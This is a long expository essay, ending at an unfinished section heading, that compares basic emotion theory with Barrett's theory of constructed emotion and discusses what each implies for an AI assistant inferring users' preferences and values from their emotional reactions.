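# Basic emotion theory and constructed emotion: the evidence, and what each implies for learning human values

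## What an emotion can reveal about what a person values

Basic emotion theory and the theory of constructed emotion are rival accounts of what emotions are and where they come from. According to basic emotion theory, a limited set of emotions such as anger, fear and disgust evolved as distinct responses to recurring problems, and all humans have them. Each has a typical expression and bodily reaction, though culture and self-control can alter what others see. According to the theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the brain creates each instance of emotion by using learned concepts to interpret signals from the body and the outside world. On this view, anger has no fixed facial expression or bodily pattern, and it can differ between people or from one occasion to another in the same person.

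The dispute in psychology matters to anyone who treats other people's emotions as evidence of what they want. Friends and parents do this routinely. Developers of AI systems have begun to try it too, because users rarely say exactly what they want and often discover it only when they see something they dislike.

### One reaction and what it might mean

A woman asks an AI assistant to tidy a report she has written. The assistant rewrites her opening paragraph. She scowls at the screen and types "fine, do it your way".

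She may be angry, as her scowl suggests, or she may just be reading the new paragraph closely, in which case her message may be a plain concession. Inferring anger from the scowl assumes that angry people tend to scowl and that people who are not angry mostly don't. The second assumption is doubtful. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), points out that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. But reading her message as a concession assumes that the typed words mean what they literally say, and most people who have received such a message would doubt that.

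An observer might go further and conclude that she wants control over her own documents. That conclusion assumes that she is angry or feels something close to anger, that she is angry about being overruled rather than about a factual error in the new paragraph, and that she would also mind being overruled next week. A more cautious observer could conclude only that she dislikes this one edit. This assumes only that her reaction is about the paragraph, but it supports no prediction about her next document.

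Several of these readings could be true at once, but they call for different responses from the assistant. If she only disliked the edit, the assistant should restore her paragraph and keep editing freely. If she wants control, it should ask before changing anything, but that would quickly irritate a user who objected to only one sentence.

### Emotions, preferences and values

In that case, the word "anger" refers both to an emotion category, a class of episodes that people group under one name, and to an emotion episode, one occurrence of an emotion in one person at one time. Barrett and colleagues insist on the distinction because episodes in one category vary so much, and few researchers on either side deny this variation. The review quotes Keltner and Cordaro, who work in the basic emotion tradition, as writing that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotional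 experience. Researchers still disagree about how much episodes vary and why. Because episodes vary, a generalisation the observer makes about anger can be true of the category but false of this woman this morning.

The observer can also describe the woman's state more coarsely, by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it feels) and its arousal (how activated or calm it feels). The observer may be fairly sure that her state is unpleasant and somewhat activated but have no idea whether to call it anger, frustration or embarrassment. The coarser description is more likely to be right, but the observer learns less from it about what she wants. Every waking moment has some valence and arousal, whether or not the person is having an emotion, so the unpleasantness could come from a headache just as well as from the edit.

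The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". "She dislikes the edit" doesn't state a preference in this sense, because it leaves out the alternative. Her scowl at the edit is consistent with several preferences. She might prefer her old paragraph to the new one, a different rewrite to either, or being asked first to not being asked.

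Her message also reveals a ranking. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On a strict reading of his proposal, an observer would record that she prefers the new paragraph because she let it stand. That is probably true in a limited sense, since at that moment she ranked giving way above arguing. But hardly anyone would conclude that she likes the paragraph, given the scowl and the tone of the message. The best reason to attend to emotion is that it can correct what a choice seems to show.

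A value is something a person considers important. One value may explain many of a person's preferences and conflict with others. Suppose the woman cares about speaking in her own voice. That would explain why she prefers her own opening paragraph, writes her own birthday cards and won't use a template for condolence letters. Yet with a deadline in ten minutes, she may prefer that the assistant finish the report in any voice, even though she still cares about speaking in her own.

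The same preference can also come from different values. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Likewise, the woman may want her old paragraph back because she wrote it, or because the rewrite dropped a caveat and made it less accurate. She will welcome any rewrite that keeps the caveats if her concern was accuracy, but not if it was authorship.

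Research on aligning AI systems with human values often treats preferences and values as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, scored 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample leans that way because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, at least three of which train models on human preference judgments. But those works are among the most influential in the field, so the omission still matters. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out the meaning that values have for the people who hold them, and that some values may have no common scale on which to rank them. For instance, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda.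 *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals. Tiredness, politeness and the deadline, for example, may all have contributed to the woman's concession.

### Reasoning backwards from a reaction

Inferring what someone wants from how they react means reasoning from an effect back to its cause. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes forward models, which use a person's beliefs, goals and desires to predict what the person will do, and inverse models, which infer these mental states from what the person did. An inverse model needs a forward model as a component.

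Many psychologists hold that emotions depend on appraisal, an evaluation of how an event affects a person's goals. If so, anyone who knows the event and the emotion can often work out the goal. *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (2023) gives the example of watching a match with a friend, whose happiness at the result shows that they were supporting the winners. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) describes someone who is surprised and happy to receive a gift, from which an observer infers both a belief (the gift was unexpected) and a desire (it was wanted).

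Probability theory turns this reasoning into a formula:

P(preference | behaviour, expression, words) ∝ P(behaviour, expression, words | preference) × P(preference)

The observer wants to know the left side, the probability that the woman has a certain preference, given what she did, how her face looked and what she typed. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable this reaction would be if she had that preference. The last term, the prior, is how probable the preference was before she reacted. If she has reversed every change to her opening paragraphs for a month, the prior for "wants control" is already high. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies likelihood by prior for each candidate preference, then scales the results so they add to one.

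A reaction therefore counts as evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If she would be just as likely to scowl and type those words whether she wanted control or merely disliked the edit, her reaction, however vivid, leaves the observer's prior unchanged.

### The linking assumption

The likelihood does not come from the woman's face. The observer has to bring it along, and bringing it along means having some theory of how people work. For behaviour it is a theory of choice. The usual one, that people choose whatever best serves their goals, is false as a general description, as Ho and Griffiths readily concede. For expressions, the observer needs a theory of emotion, and its contribution is clearer if the likelihood of the scowl is written out, with the situation held fixed:

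P(scowl | preference) = Σ P(scowl | emotion) × P(emotion | preference)

The sum is over the emotions she might be feeling, including the possibility that she feels none. We assume that what she wants affects her face only through what she feels. This is a simplification, because people also scowl on purpose.

P(scowl | emotion) is the probability that a person scowls given the emotion they feel. Reliability is how often a signal accompanies an emotion, such as a scowl in anger. Specificity is how far the signal is confined to that emotion. Reliability seems to be low. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the facial configuration that basic emotion theory predicts appeared on average in about 22% of episodes of the corresponding emotion. If people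 scowled in a fifth of their angry episodes and at almost no other time, a scowl would still be excellent evidence of anger, though a calm face would be little evidence against it. But people also scowl when they concentrate, which makes a scowl weaker evidence of anger.

P(emotion | preference) describes how what a person wants affects what they feel. It contains the linking assumption, which we need to infer what a person wants or values from an observed emotion. In the case of the report, the assumption might be that people get angry when someone blocks a thing they want. Better emotion recognition cannot replace this assumption. A perfect anger detector would establish that the woman was angry, but not whether she was angry about the paragraph, about being overruled, or about the hour.

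People seem to share assumptions about how emotions relate to goals, at least for simple stories. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, wrote short scenarios about characters such as Amy, who is applying to two colleges and prefers one of them. Some questions gave participants the outcome, Amy's emotion and how much control she thought she had, and asked which college she had wanted. Participants chose the majority's answer 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead had to infer which of four emotions a character felt from the outcome and the character's appraisals, agreement was 64%, against 25% for guessing. But observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about a real person. The scenarios also made the task easy by naming the emotion and offering only two possible goals, whereas the assistant has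 no such list to choose from.

Some engineers now state their linking assumption openly. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts an assistant to each user by measuring how the model's internal states shift when that user asks for a revision, averaging the shifts over many conversations, and adding the average back in when the model answers a new question. The method does not involve emotion, but it assumes that people who ask for changes are trying to get something they will like better. The paper expresses this as an inequality in which the user's satisfaction is, on average, higher with the reply after an intervention than with the reply before it. According to the paper, any single change may reflect a factual correction or a shift of topic instead of a lasting preference, so the method relies on averaging to bring out what recurs.

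In their tests, the best version of the method raised the rating of the smaller model's replies on new topics from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess. With that gap, the steered reply should win about four comparisons in five. But the 40 users were simulated, and another language model judged the replies, so the result doesn't show how well the assumption fits real people, who get tired and sarcastic. A message like "Fine, do it your way" would violate the assumption. Although it comes after an edit and looks like feedback, she has stopped trying to improve the reply.

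People also adjust their reactions to whoever receives them. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, human teachers gave a beginner a high reward for a moderately good move and gave an expert a low or even negative reward for the same move. The woman's scowl might therefore reflect what she expected of the assistant more than how bad the paragraph was. Even a correctly inferred preference may not apply to the next request. For example, someone who dislikes any change to the wording of her reports may be happy to have her shopping list rearranged. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models decide whether to apply or suppress what earlier conversations revealed, and suppression is the right answer when the preference is irrelevant or conflicts with what the user intends.

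### Why there is no agreed definition of emotion

Researchers disagree about what an emotion is, which makes all of this harder. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), an essay with replies from thirteen experts, traces much of the disagreement to measurement. Anger can't be scored against right answers the way a memory test can. Only the person feeling it knows how angry she is, and her report, her pulse and her behaviour need not agree. Researchers then differ over which of these to trust. Some reserve "emotion" for conscious experience, which leaves them unable to study emotions in animals. Others use the word for the lasting unpleasant state that follows a puff of air to the eye, in mice as well as people. One of the experts thinks evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because two scientific traditions use the same words for different things. Van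 Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) are more hopeful in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*. They find that basic emotion theorists mostly ask how emotions evolved while constructionists mostly ask what causes an episode, and that both largely agree on what emotions are good for.

That may explain some of the disagreement, but the theories still differ on the likelihood, P(scowl | anger). If basic emotion theory is right, a researcher can estimate this probability from many people and apply it to the woman at her desk, with allowances for her manners and upbringing. If the theory of constructed emotion is right, the probability may change with the person and the setting, and an average across strangers could badly mislead an assistant that has never seen her scowl before.

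## Basic emotion theory: distinct responses shared by all humans

Basic emotion theorists think a scowl is evidence of anger because evolution linked the two. Our ancestors repeatedly faced problems such as rivals, predators and spoiled food, and those who reacted quickly and appropriately left more descendants. Anger prepares a person to fight, and fear to run. Since everyone's ancestors faced these problems, everyone alive should have inherited much the same reactions.

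### From Darwin to Ekman

Charles Darwin set out the first form of the theory in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), where he treated human expressions as products of evolution and compared them with those of other animals. Many psychologists of the next century thought instead that people learn what facial expressions mean from their culture, much as they learn words. In 1962 the psychologist Silvan Tomkins returned to Darwin's side and proposed a set of inborn "affect programs", nine in all, including one for bad smells that he named dissmell.

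Two other psychologists, Carroll Izard and Paul Ekman, independently tested whether people in different cultures read facial expressions the same way. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) recalls that he used to think expressions were learned and that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to tell emotions apart. He gave up both beliefs because of his results, including those from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea.

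Izard gave conscious feeling a larger role than Ekman did. He called feelings the key component of human emotions in a reply to Barrett titled *Emotion Feelings Stem from Evolution and Neurobiological Development, Not From Conceptual Acts*. Ekman left feeling out of his criteria because researchers knew too little about how it relates to the rest of an emotion.

### What makes an emotion basic

Ekman uses "basic" to make two claims. The first is that there are several separate emotions, which differ in more than how pleasant or arousing they are. The second is that evolution shaped them to deal with "fundamental life-tasks" such as losses and dangers. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. In 1924 the psychologist Floyd Allport suggested that all humans might learn the disgust face, because every infant makes certain movements when bringing up bad food and could learn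 to make them in response to anything distasteful. Ekman admitted that nobody had run a decisive test of this idea, though he thought it explained the smile less well.

Paul Ekman proposed that each basic emotion has its own universal signal, bodily pattern and kind of triggering event. He thought the evidence was strongest for signals, at least for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust. It was weaker for contempt, and for surprise, which people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish from fear. On bodily patterns, he and his colleagues had found that the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and blood vessels involuntarily, responds differently in anger, fear and disgust. More blood goes to the hands in anger and to the large muscles in fear. They later found the same patterns among the Minangkabau of Sumatra. The triggering events are universal only in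 general terms. Losing someone important brings sadness in many cultures and perhaps all, but cultures differ over who counts as important.

His other six criteria separate emotions from moods, attitudes and similar states. Other primates show comparable expressions, and face and body change together to some degree. Emotions follow an automatic appraisal and come unbidden, so people can't simply decide to have one. They also start fast and last only seconds. But when people who had been filmed told Ekman they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, the video showed them expressing it several times. He concluded that they were adding up several short episodes.

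He didn't treat any one of the nine characteristics as the hallmark of emotion. His team found no distinctive autonomic pattern for enjoyment or surprise, but he kept both on his list of emotions, reasoning that neither calls for a particular action and so no pattern would have evolved to prepare the body for one. The positive emotions were a harder problem for his theory. Relief, amusement and pride in an achievement feel quite different, yet people show all of them with the same smile, in which the skin around the eyes draws inward. He considered treating them as one family, but said he would want evidence that they shared physiology and triggers before using that grouping to defend the theory.

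By a family, Ekman meant a theme with variations. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 anger expressions, all with lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and a tightened lip muscle. The expressions differ in whether the lips are pressed shut or open in a square, and in which other muscles are involved. The theme probably comes from evolution, and the variations come from learning and the occasion. Annoyance, resentment and fury all belong to the anger family. Jealousy is not a family. Ekman calls it a plot, which involves three people and their history, and in which the spurned person may feel anger, sadness or fear. This is awkward for anyone using the theory to work out what people want, because the plot is far more informative than the emotion. An observer who knows that a man is jealous knows whose affection he wants, but couldn't learn this from knowing only that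 he is angry.

### From trigger to expression

Ekman developed Tomkins's affect programme in the 1970s. In his account, an appraisal mechanism checks each event against situations that mattered to a person's ancestors and others that have mattered to that person. For the woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote, the match might be that someone has made her lose a goal, which Stein and Trabasso, two psychologists Ekman cites, regard as the core of anger. The match sets off the programme, which simultaneously lowers her brows, sends blood to her hands and prepares her body for a fight. All this can begin in a fraction of a second, before she is aware of it.

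Her response may be slower. Ekman thought that words and indirect events often call for extended appraisal, which is slow and conscious, and a rewritten paragraph is such an event. While she works out what the assistant has done, she may be stirred up without yet feeling a specific emotion. Even automatic appraisal relies on learning. Ekman doubted that inheritance alone is enough for it, except perhaps when the ground gives way or something flies at a person's face.

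Other people may see little of this. Ekman and Friesen used the term "display rules" for learned habits about which emotions to show to whom. These habits may lead someone to hide, tone down or exaggerate an emotion, depending on the occasion and who is watching. According to Ekman, people control their posture more easily than their face, their face more easily than their voice, and their voice probably more easily than the autonomic changes. An annoyed customer may therefore look calm but sound annoyed. In *Facial expressions*, Ekman (1999) also distinguishes several types of smile, only one of which goes with enjoyment.

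By 1992 Ekman had become less attached to the affect programme. In a footnote he wrote that a basic emotions view doesn't depend on it, and that he was weighing it against a neural network. Critics have since called the affect programme outmoded. *A New, Better BET* (Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff, 2018) argues that minor adjustments can save basic emotion theory, and recasts it in terms of enactivism, a philosophical view that explains minds through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings.

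### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied brain circuits rather than facial expressions. After four decades of research, mostly on animals, he argued in *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains* (2011) that all mammals share at least seven emotional systems. These systems lie beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in evolutionarily old regions that are similar in rats and humans. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish the circuits from everyday emotions. FEAR, for example, is a network running from the amygdala to the midbrain, whereas a person's fear of a tax audit also involves memory and thought.

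| System | What arouses it | What the animal does | How it feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Signs of something the animal needs, or nothing in particular | Explores, forages, hunts | Eager, curious |
| RAGE | Frustration, restraint | Attacks or defends itself | Angry |
| FEAR | Danger, or a place where it was hurt before | Freezes or flees | Anxious |
| LUST | Sex hormones, especially from puberty on | Courts and mates | Sexual desire |
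| CARE | Hormonal changes late in pregnancy | Looks after its young | Devoted |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Separation from a caretaker | Cries out | Distressed; in humans, sad |
| PLAY | Companions, after a time without play | Chases and wrestles | Joyful |

Panksepp thought SEEKING had the widest reach of his systems, taking some part in nearly everything an animal does. It relies on the chemical messenger dopamine and drives the animal to explore. At first the drive has no particular object, but learning directs it towards food, water or a mate. A cat stalking a bird is driven by SEEKING and a cornered cat by RAGE, even though both may end up biting.

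Panksepp called these systems primary processes. He classed learning and memory as secondary processes, and thought and language as tertiary. In his view, psychologists who study human adults mostly observe the tertiary level and mistake it for the source of emotion. He therefore did not object to the idea that people build elaborate feelings out of concepts, as long as those feelings build on the older primary systems.

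Panksepp's most distinctive claim is that affects, or raw feelings, are "intrinsic brain value systems" that signal how well an animal is surviving. Pleasant feelings go with conditions that support survival, and unpleasant ones with conditions that may threaten it. A puppy doesn't have to learn that being alone is bad, because its PANIC system makes it feel bad from the start. If the sound of keys regularly comes before being left, the puppy learns to dread that sound too. Panksepp concludes that rewards and punishments work only because they change how an animal feels. He calls this the Law of Affect. He relies heavily on experiments in which animals switch electrical stimulation of these circuits on or off. Some AI researchers have borrowed his scheme.

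If he is right, everyone starts life with some of the same likes and dislikes. But "value" here means only that something registers as good or bad. RAGE might explain why the woman dislikes being overruled, but not why she cares about her opening paragraph and would happily let the assistant reformat her footnotes.

Panksepp's list also only partly matches Ekman's, though both scientists were describing the same inheritance. van Heijst and colleagues report a consensus among basic emotion theorists on at least five emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Panksepp's seven don't include disgust, and he puts feelings that come directly from taste and smell in a separate class. Ekman's list has no counterpart to LUST or CARE. The lists differ partly because Ekman studied faces, where he could find emotions that people signal, while Panksepp stimulated the brains of rats and found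 states that drive their behavior.

### More categories and blurred borders

Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and Jessica Tracy are among the psychologists who have revised the theory, keeping its evolutionary premise but treating emotional signals as more flexible. Emotion Researcher's *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, an essay by supporters of the revision, describes emotions as adaptive responses to threats and opportunities, such as an adversary's threat or the cry of one's child. In their revised account, an expression unfolds over time in the face, voice and body together, so a photograph of a face leaves much of it out. Pride, for example, shows more in a raised head and an expanded chest than in the face.

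On this view, a signal makes an emotion more probable without guaranteeing it, and several weak signals together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a scowl is twice as likely when someone is angry as when they are not, and a sharp tone of voice is three times as likely. If the two signals are independent both among angry people and among people who are not angry, observing both multiplies the odds of anger by six, while observing only the scowl doubles them.

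In *Semantic Space Theory*, Cowen and Keltner (2021) ask how many distinct kinds any set of emotional responses contains, which concepts describe them most precisely, and whether the kinds are separate or shade into one another. A later summary by Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Cowen reports blends of more than 20 kinds of emotion, with no sharp boundaries between them. Hume AI, a company Cowen founded, lists the summary among its research. The lack of sharp boundaries is a change to the theory, since Ekman wrote in 1992 that he did not propose fuzzy boundaries between his families of emotion.

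### What 2,185 videos made people feel

Much of the case for so many categories comes from Cowen and Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They took 34 emotions from the lists of prominent theorists and searched the internet for short videos likely to evoke them. 853 English-speaking Americans each watched 30 of the 2,185 clips, and nine to 17 people saw each clip. One group ticked which of the 34 emotions they had felt. A second rated their feelings from 1 to 9 on 14 scales, such as valence, arousal and effort, and a third chose labels from a list of 600.

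To count the kinds of feeling, Cowen and Keltner split the judgements of each clip in half and looked for patterns that recurred in both halves. If people in both halves report awe at the same clips, and reports of other emotions can't account for the pattern, awe counts as a separate dimension. They found 27 such dimensions. Ratings on the 14 scales could not fully account for the words people ticked, but the words captured most of the information in the ratings. The categories also blended into each other, for instance from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust.

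Barrett and three co-authors (2018) praised the use of so many clips, but they argued that people who tick words from a ready-made list will confirm the categories on the list, and that the statistical method favoured this result. They would have had participants rate everything on continuous scales, then checked whether categories emerged. They also pointed out that the analysis used the average response to each clip, although people differ in how finely they distinguish their own feelings. Their deeper complaint was that a category such as "anger" leaves out much of what an observer needs to know. Anger can feel pleasant or unpleasant, and an angry person may be preparing to attack or may feel defeated.

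Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data rather than assuming it in advance. The conventional procedure that Barrett preferred keeps only dimensions involving more than one item, so it would miss a feeling like awe if people reported it differently from everything else. They also said they had found 27 dimensions joined by gradients, not the 27 clusters Barrett had described.

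They are right that the method could have returned a much smaller number, but it could not have returned more than 34 or found a feeling that none of the 34 words helps to describe. This is less worrying because the other group chose from 600 words, although someone still had to decide which words to include.

Later work suggests that the figure of 27 depends largely on the counting rule. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, discuss a study in which two of them showed people the same videos and collected continuous ratings on 28 scales. They found three dimensions: valence, arousal and one they called generalizability. Cowen and Keltner had counted every pattern that people reported reliably, however little of the variation it explained, whereas this study looked for the fewest dimensions that would account for most of the differences in ratings. If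 viewers reliably told awe from admiration, but clips differed mostly in how pleasant they were, the first method would count awe and admiration separately and the second would give the distinction little weight. Lin and colleagues consider both approaches defensible. They suggest that the 27 dimensions show how people tell emotion concepts apart, while the three account for most of the variation in what people experience.

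An observer who wants to know what someone cares about may well need to notice small differences between emotions. Awe and amusement are both pleasant, but a person awed by a cathedral wants something different from a person amused by it. But a study of English-speaking Americans cannot show that an emotion category is universal, let alone that it evolved. A constructionist would also expect people who know many emotion concepts to report many kinds of feeling.

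### What the versions share, and whether they can fail

Barrett and Lida, who are critics, argue that Ekman, Izard, Panksepp, and Cowen and Keltner all assume a universal set of emotion categories and look for the features that make each one biologically and psychologically distinct. That description is fair, and these theorists also agree that evolution produced the categories and that valence and arousal alone cannot describe them. A theorist can hold these shared views without believing in an affect programme. The theorists disagree on other points. Ekman expects each emotion to have a distinctive signal, while Panksepp bases his case on circuits beneath the cortex and relies little on the human face. Ekman defends firm boundaries between emotions, which Cowen and Keltner reject. Izard held that the separate emotions appear early in infancy, but Ekman thought critics had convincingly challenged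 Izard's evidence.

Basic emotion theory has so many versions that it risks being compatible with any finding. If an angry person shows no sign of anger, a defender can appeal to display rules, or to Ekman's suggestion that a weak emotion may not reach the threshold for expression. If an emotion lacks a bodily pattern, the defender can say that one may not have been useful. If a person's face doesn't match the expected expression, the defender can say that they may be feeling a blend of emotions.

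Ekman answers that his criteria are questions for research, and that some results would have proved him wrong. For example, Ekman (1993) writes that no one has found a picture that at least 70% of one cultural group judged to show one of five emotions (fear, anger, disgust, sadness or enjoyment) and a similar share of another group judged to show a different one. Such a finding would have been very damaging. But this test is easy for the theory to pass, because a picture counts against it only if a large majority in each culture agrees on an emotion and the two cultures choose different ones. If 90% of people in one country saw fear in a face and people in another country split evenly among four emotions, Ekman could still say that no one had found such a picture.

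Display rules can be tested too. If they explain why angry people so often fail to scowl, people who aren't trying to hide their anger should scowl much more often. Ekman expected face and body to change together in people who had not suppressed their feelings, either at that moment or as a lifelong habit. A low rate of scowling among people with no reason to hide their anger would therefore count against his theory. He made a riskier claim about the brain. Although his theory didn't require a distinctive autonomic pattern for every emotion, he held that each must have its own pattern of activity in the central nervous system, absent from other mental activity. He admitted that this went far beyond the data he had.

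Cowen and Keltner defend the revised theory on the grounds that they compare it directly with its rivals. Their analysis would have counted against emotion categories if valence, arousal and the other scales had explained all the words people ticked. A theory of probabilistic signals can also be shown to be false, provided that researchers say in advance which signals they expect and how much more often these should occur with one emotion than with others. People need not scowl every time they are angry. But if people in some culture scowled no more often when angry than when concentrating, a scowl there would not be evidence of anger rather than concentration, and the claim that scowling is a universal sign of anger would be false.

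## The theory of constructed emotion: episodes assembled from feeling and concepts

An angry person may scowl, cry, laugh or go quiet. Basic emotion theorists attribute much of this variety to display rules, blended emotions and weak signals. Constructionists think variety is a normal feature of emotion. In their view, the brain uses what it has learned on earlier occasions to build a response that suits the current one, and people call many of these responses "anger" because their culture has taught them to group such responses together.

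### Core affect and the emotion paradox

In 2003 the psychologist James Russell introduced an approach called psychological construction. It starts from core affect, a feeling that is always present and is described by its valence and arousal. Russell proposed that core affect becomes part of an emotion, such as fear, when the person attributes it to something and the episode resembles their idea of that emotion. He looked for the ingredients of emotion in the mind, whereas earlier constructionists had mostly looked for them in society, such as in roles, beliefs and the way other people behave.

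Three years later Barrett described what she called the emotion paradox. People feel anger and sadness vividly and easily see both in others, but researchers who measured brains and bodies had not found consistent evidence of separate states that match those words. She proposed that perceivers create the divisions between emotions. Core affect varies continuously, as the wavelength of light does, and people experience distinct emotions for much the same reason that they see bands of colour in a rainbow. In Barrett's first theory, the conceptual act theory, the mind turns core affect into an emotion by categorising it with a concept suited to the situation.

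She revised this in 2017 with the theory of constructed emotion. In the new version, as Barrett and Lida explain in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, emotions do not arise from categorising affect. Valence and arousal are summaries that the brain computes while it makes sense of everything else, so the feeling is not complete before a concept is applied. Critics often have the older version in mind, or a cruder one. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* presents the theory as built on a model in which every emotion reduces to valence and arousal. According to Barrett and Lida, no modern constructionist believes that. Thoughts and memories also have valence and arousal, so these two properties cannot be what makes a state an emotion.

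Barrett, Atzil and colleagues wrote the latest full statement of the theory, *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (2025), to reject a proposal by van Heijst and colleagues that basic emotion theory could explain bodily states and constructionism the feelings that follow. Constructionists want to explain the bodily states as well.

### How the brain makes an episode

Barrett thinks the brain's main job is to run the body efficiently. Much of this work is allostasis, which means anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. For example, a runner's heart speeds up on the start line, before the muscles need the extra oxygen.

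To do this, the brain has to work out what state the body is in through interoception, the modelling of signals from the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. These signals are ambiguous, since a racing heart could come from stairs, coffee or danger. The brain receives only the effects and has to infer the causes, much as a person has to interpret someone else's scowl.

Barrett's answer to this problem draws on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and checks those predictions against the input it receives. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) applies the idea to the inside of the body, where the brain's predictions steer the reflexes that control the organs. When a prediction doesn't match the body's state, the brain can reduce the mismatch in several ways. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and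 predictive selfhood* gives the example of falling blood sugar. The brain can update its model, so that the person feels hungry, trigger automatic bodily changes that release stored energy, or get the person to eat.

Suppose a man is standing in a park with his heart beating 120 times a minute while a large dog runs towards him. His brain assembles pieces of past occasions that resemble this one, perhaps a bite when he was nine and a neighbour's dog throwing itself at a gate. These occasions looked and sounded different, but all of them involved a threat and a need to get away. His brain turns this rough plan to escape into detailed commands for his heart, lungs and legs. It also sends copies of the commands to sensory areas, where they serve as predictions of what he will see, hear and feel if he carries the commands out.

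His brain prepares several responses, such as running, shouting and keeping still. Incoming signals help select the one that fits best. The dog is close and there is nowhere to go, so he freezes with his heart pounding, and the whole event is an episode of fear.

An hour later he is waiting for the start of a race, and his heart is again beating 120 times a minute. The crowd and the number on his shirt are like those at other races, most of which he enjoyed. This time the summary is closer to "reward" than to "threat", and the plan is to run forwards. The pounding in his chest is now part of his excitement. His heart rate was the same in both episodes, but his brain gave it a different meaning each time and planned a different response.

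His brain can also be wrong. If the dog drops a ball at his feet, the signals no longer match the predictions, a mismatch called a prediction error. His brain may recategorise the event at once, so that he feels amused while his heart is still racing. It may also learn from the error and make a milder prediction the next time a loose dog approaches. How much it learns depends partly on how much weight it gives the error.

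West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, connect this process with core affect. They suggest that valence comes from predicting that something will help or harm the person, and arousal from predicting a need to act or to pay closer attention. If they are right, the man feels bad before the dog does anything because his brain predicts harm.

In Barrett's theory, the man's heart is racing because his brain has already begun to prepare for action, using the same category that gives the racing its meaning. The category is not a label added after his heart starts to race. Barrett's account reverses the order in Ekman's, in which an appraisal of the event sets off the response. For Barrett and Lida, an appraisal such as "this is dangerous" describes how the man experiences the situation and does not cause his fear.

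### Categorising before perceiving

Barrett's theory depends on categorisation happening early, while the brain is still preparing to perceive and act. In *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, Barrett and Miller (2026) argue that all categorisation works this way. They think that when someone meets a small, furry, purring animal, the brain starts from a rough plan, such as approaching or avoiding, and uses it to interpret edges and sounds as they arrive. In the traditional view, the person first detects the edges and sounds, then combines them into an object, matches the object to a stored idea of a cat, and decides whether to stroke it.

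On this view, the brain puts together a category for the purpose at hand, even for ordinary objects, and the features that count change with the purpose. Memory therefore holds no single idea of a cat. A good pet cat is soft and placid, while a good mouser is quick and a little aggressive. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World*, a bruised apple is food to someone who is exhausted and hungry, but a poor piece of fruit to someone who has just eaten.

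Barrett and Miller base much of their case on anatomy. The sensory areas of the cortex contain many small neurons with few connections. The neurons become fewer, larger and better connected towards what they call the limbic edge, a set of areas closely involved in regulating the body. As signals travel inwards, they lose detail and become summaries. Predictions travel outwards and gain detail, so a summary such as "threat" can become specific movements and expected sensations.

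They also point out that far more connections carry signals outwards than inwards. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, around 90% of the connections bring in signals from other parts of the cortex. Neurons there also respond differently to the same input in different contexts, which would be odd if each signalled only one feature of the world.

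This is good evidence that the rest of the brain influences perception from an early stage. It is weaker evidence that the influence consists of predictions about the body's needs, because we can't tell what signals connections carry by counting them. Barrett and Miller acknowledge that nobody has precise figures for the whole cortex and that researchers still dispute how well the flow of signals can be predicted from its layers. In one study they cite, learning a category made the relevant differences stand out most in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but the researchers did not specifically examine the limbic areas where categories are supposed to begin.

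It is also uncertain where categorisation starts in the brain. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa told Quanta Magazine that placing the source of predictions in the limbic core departs from most work on visual categorisation. Barrett told the magazine that any starting point is arbitrary, because signals constantly flow in both directions. Her answer is reasonable for a loop, but it makes the claim about where categories begin harder to test.

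### Population thinking

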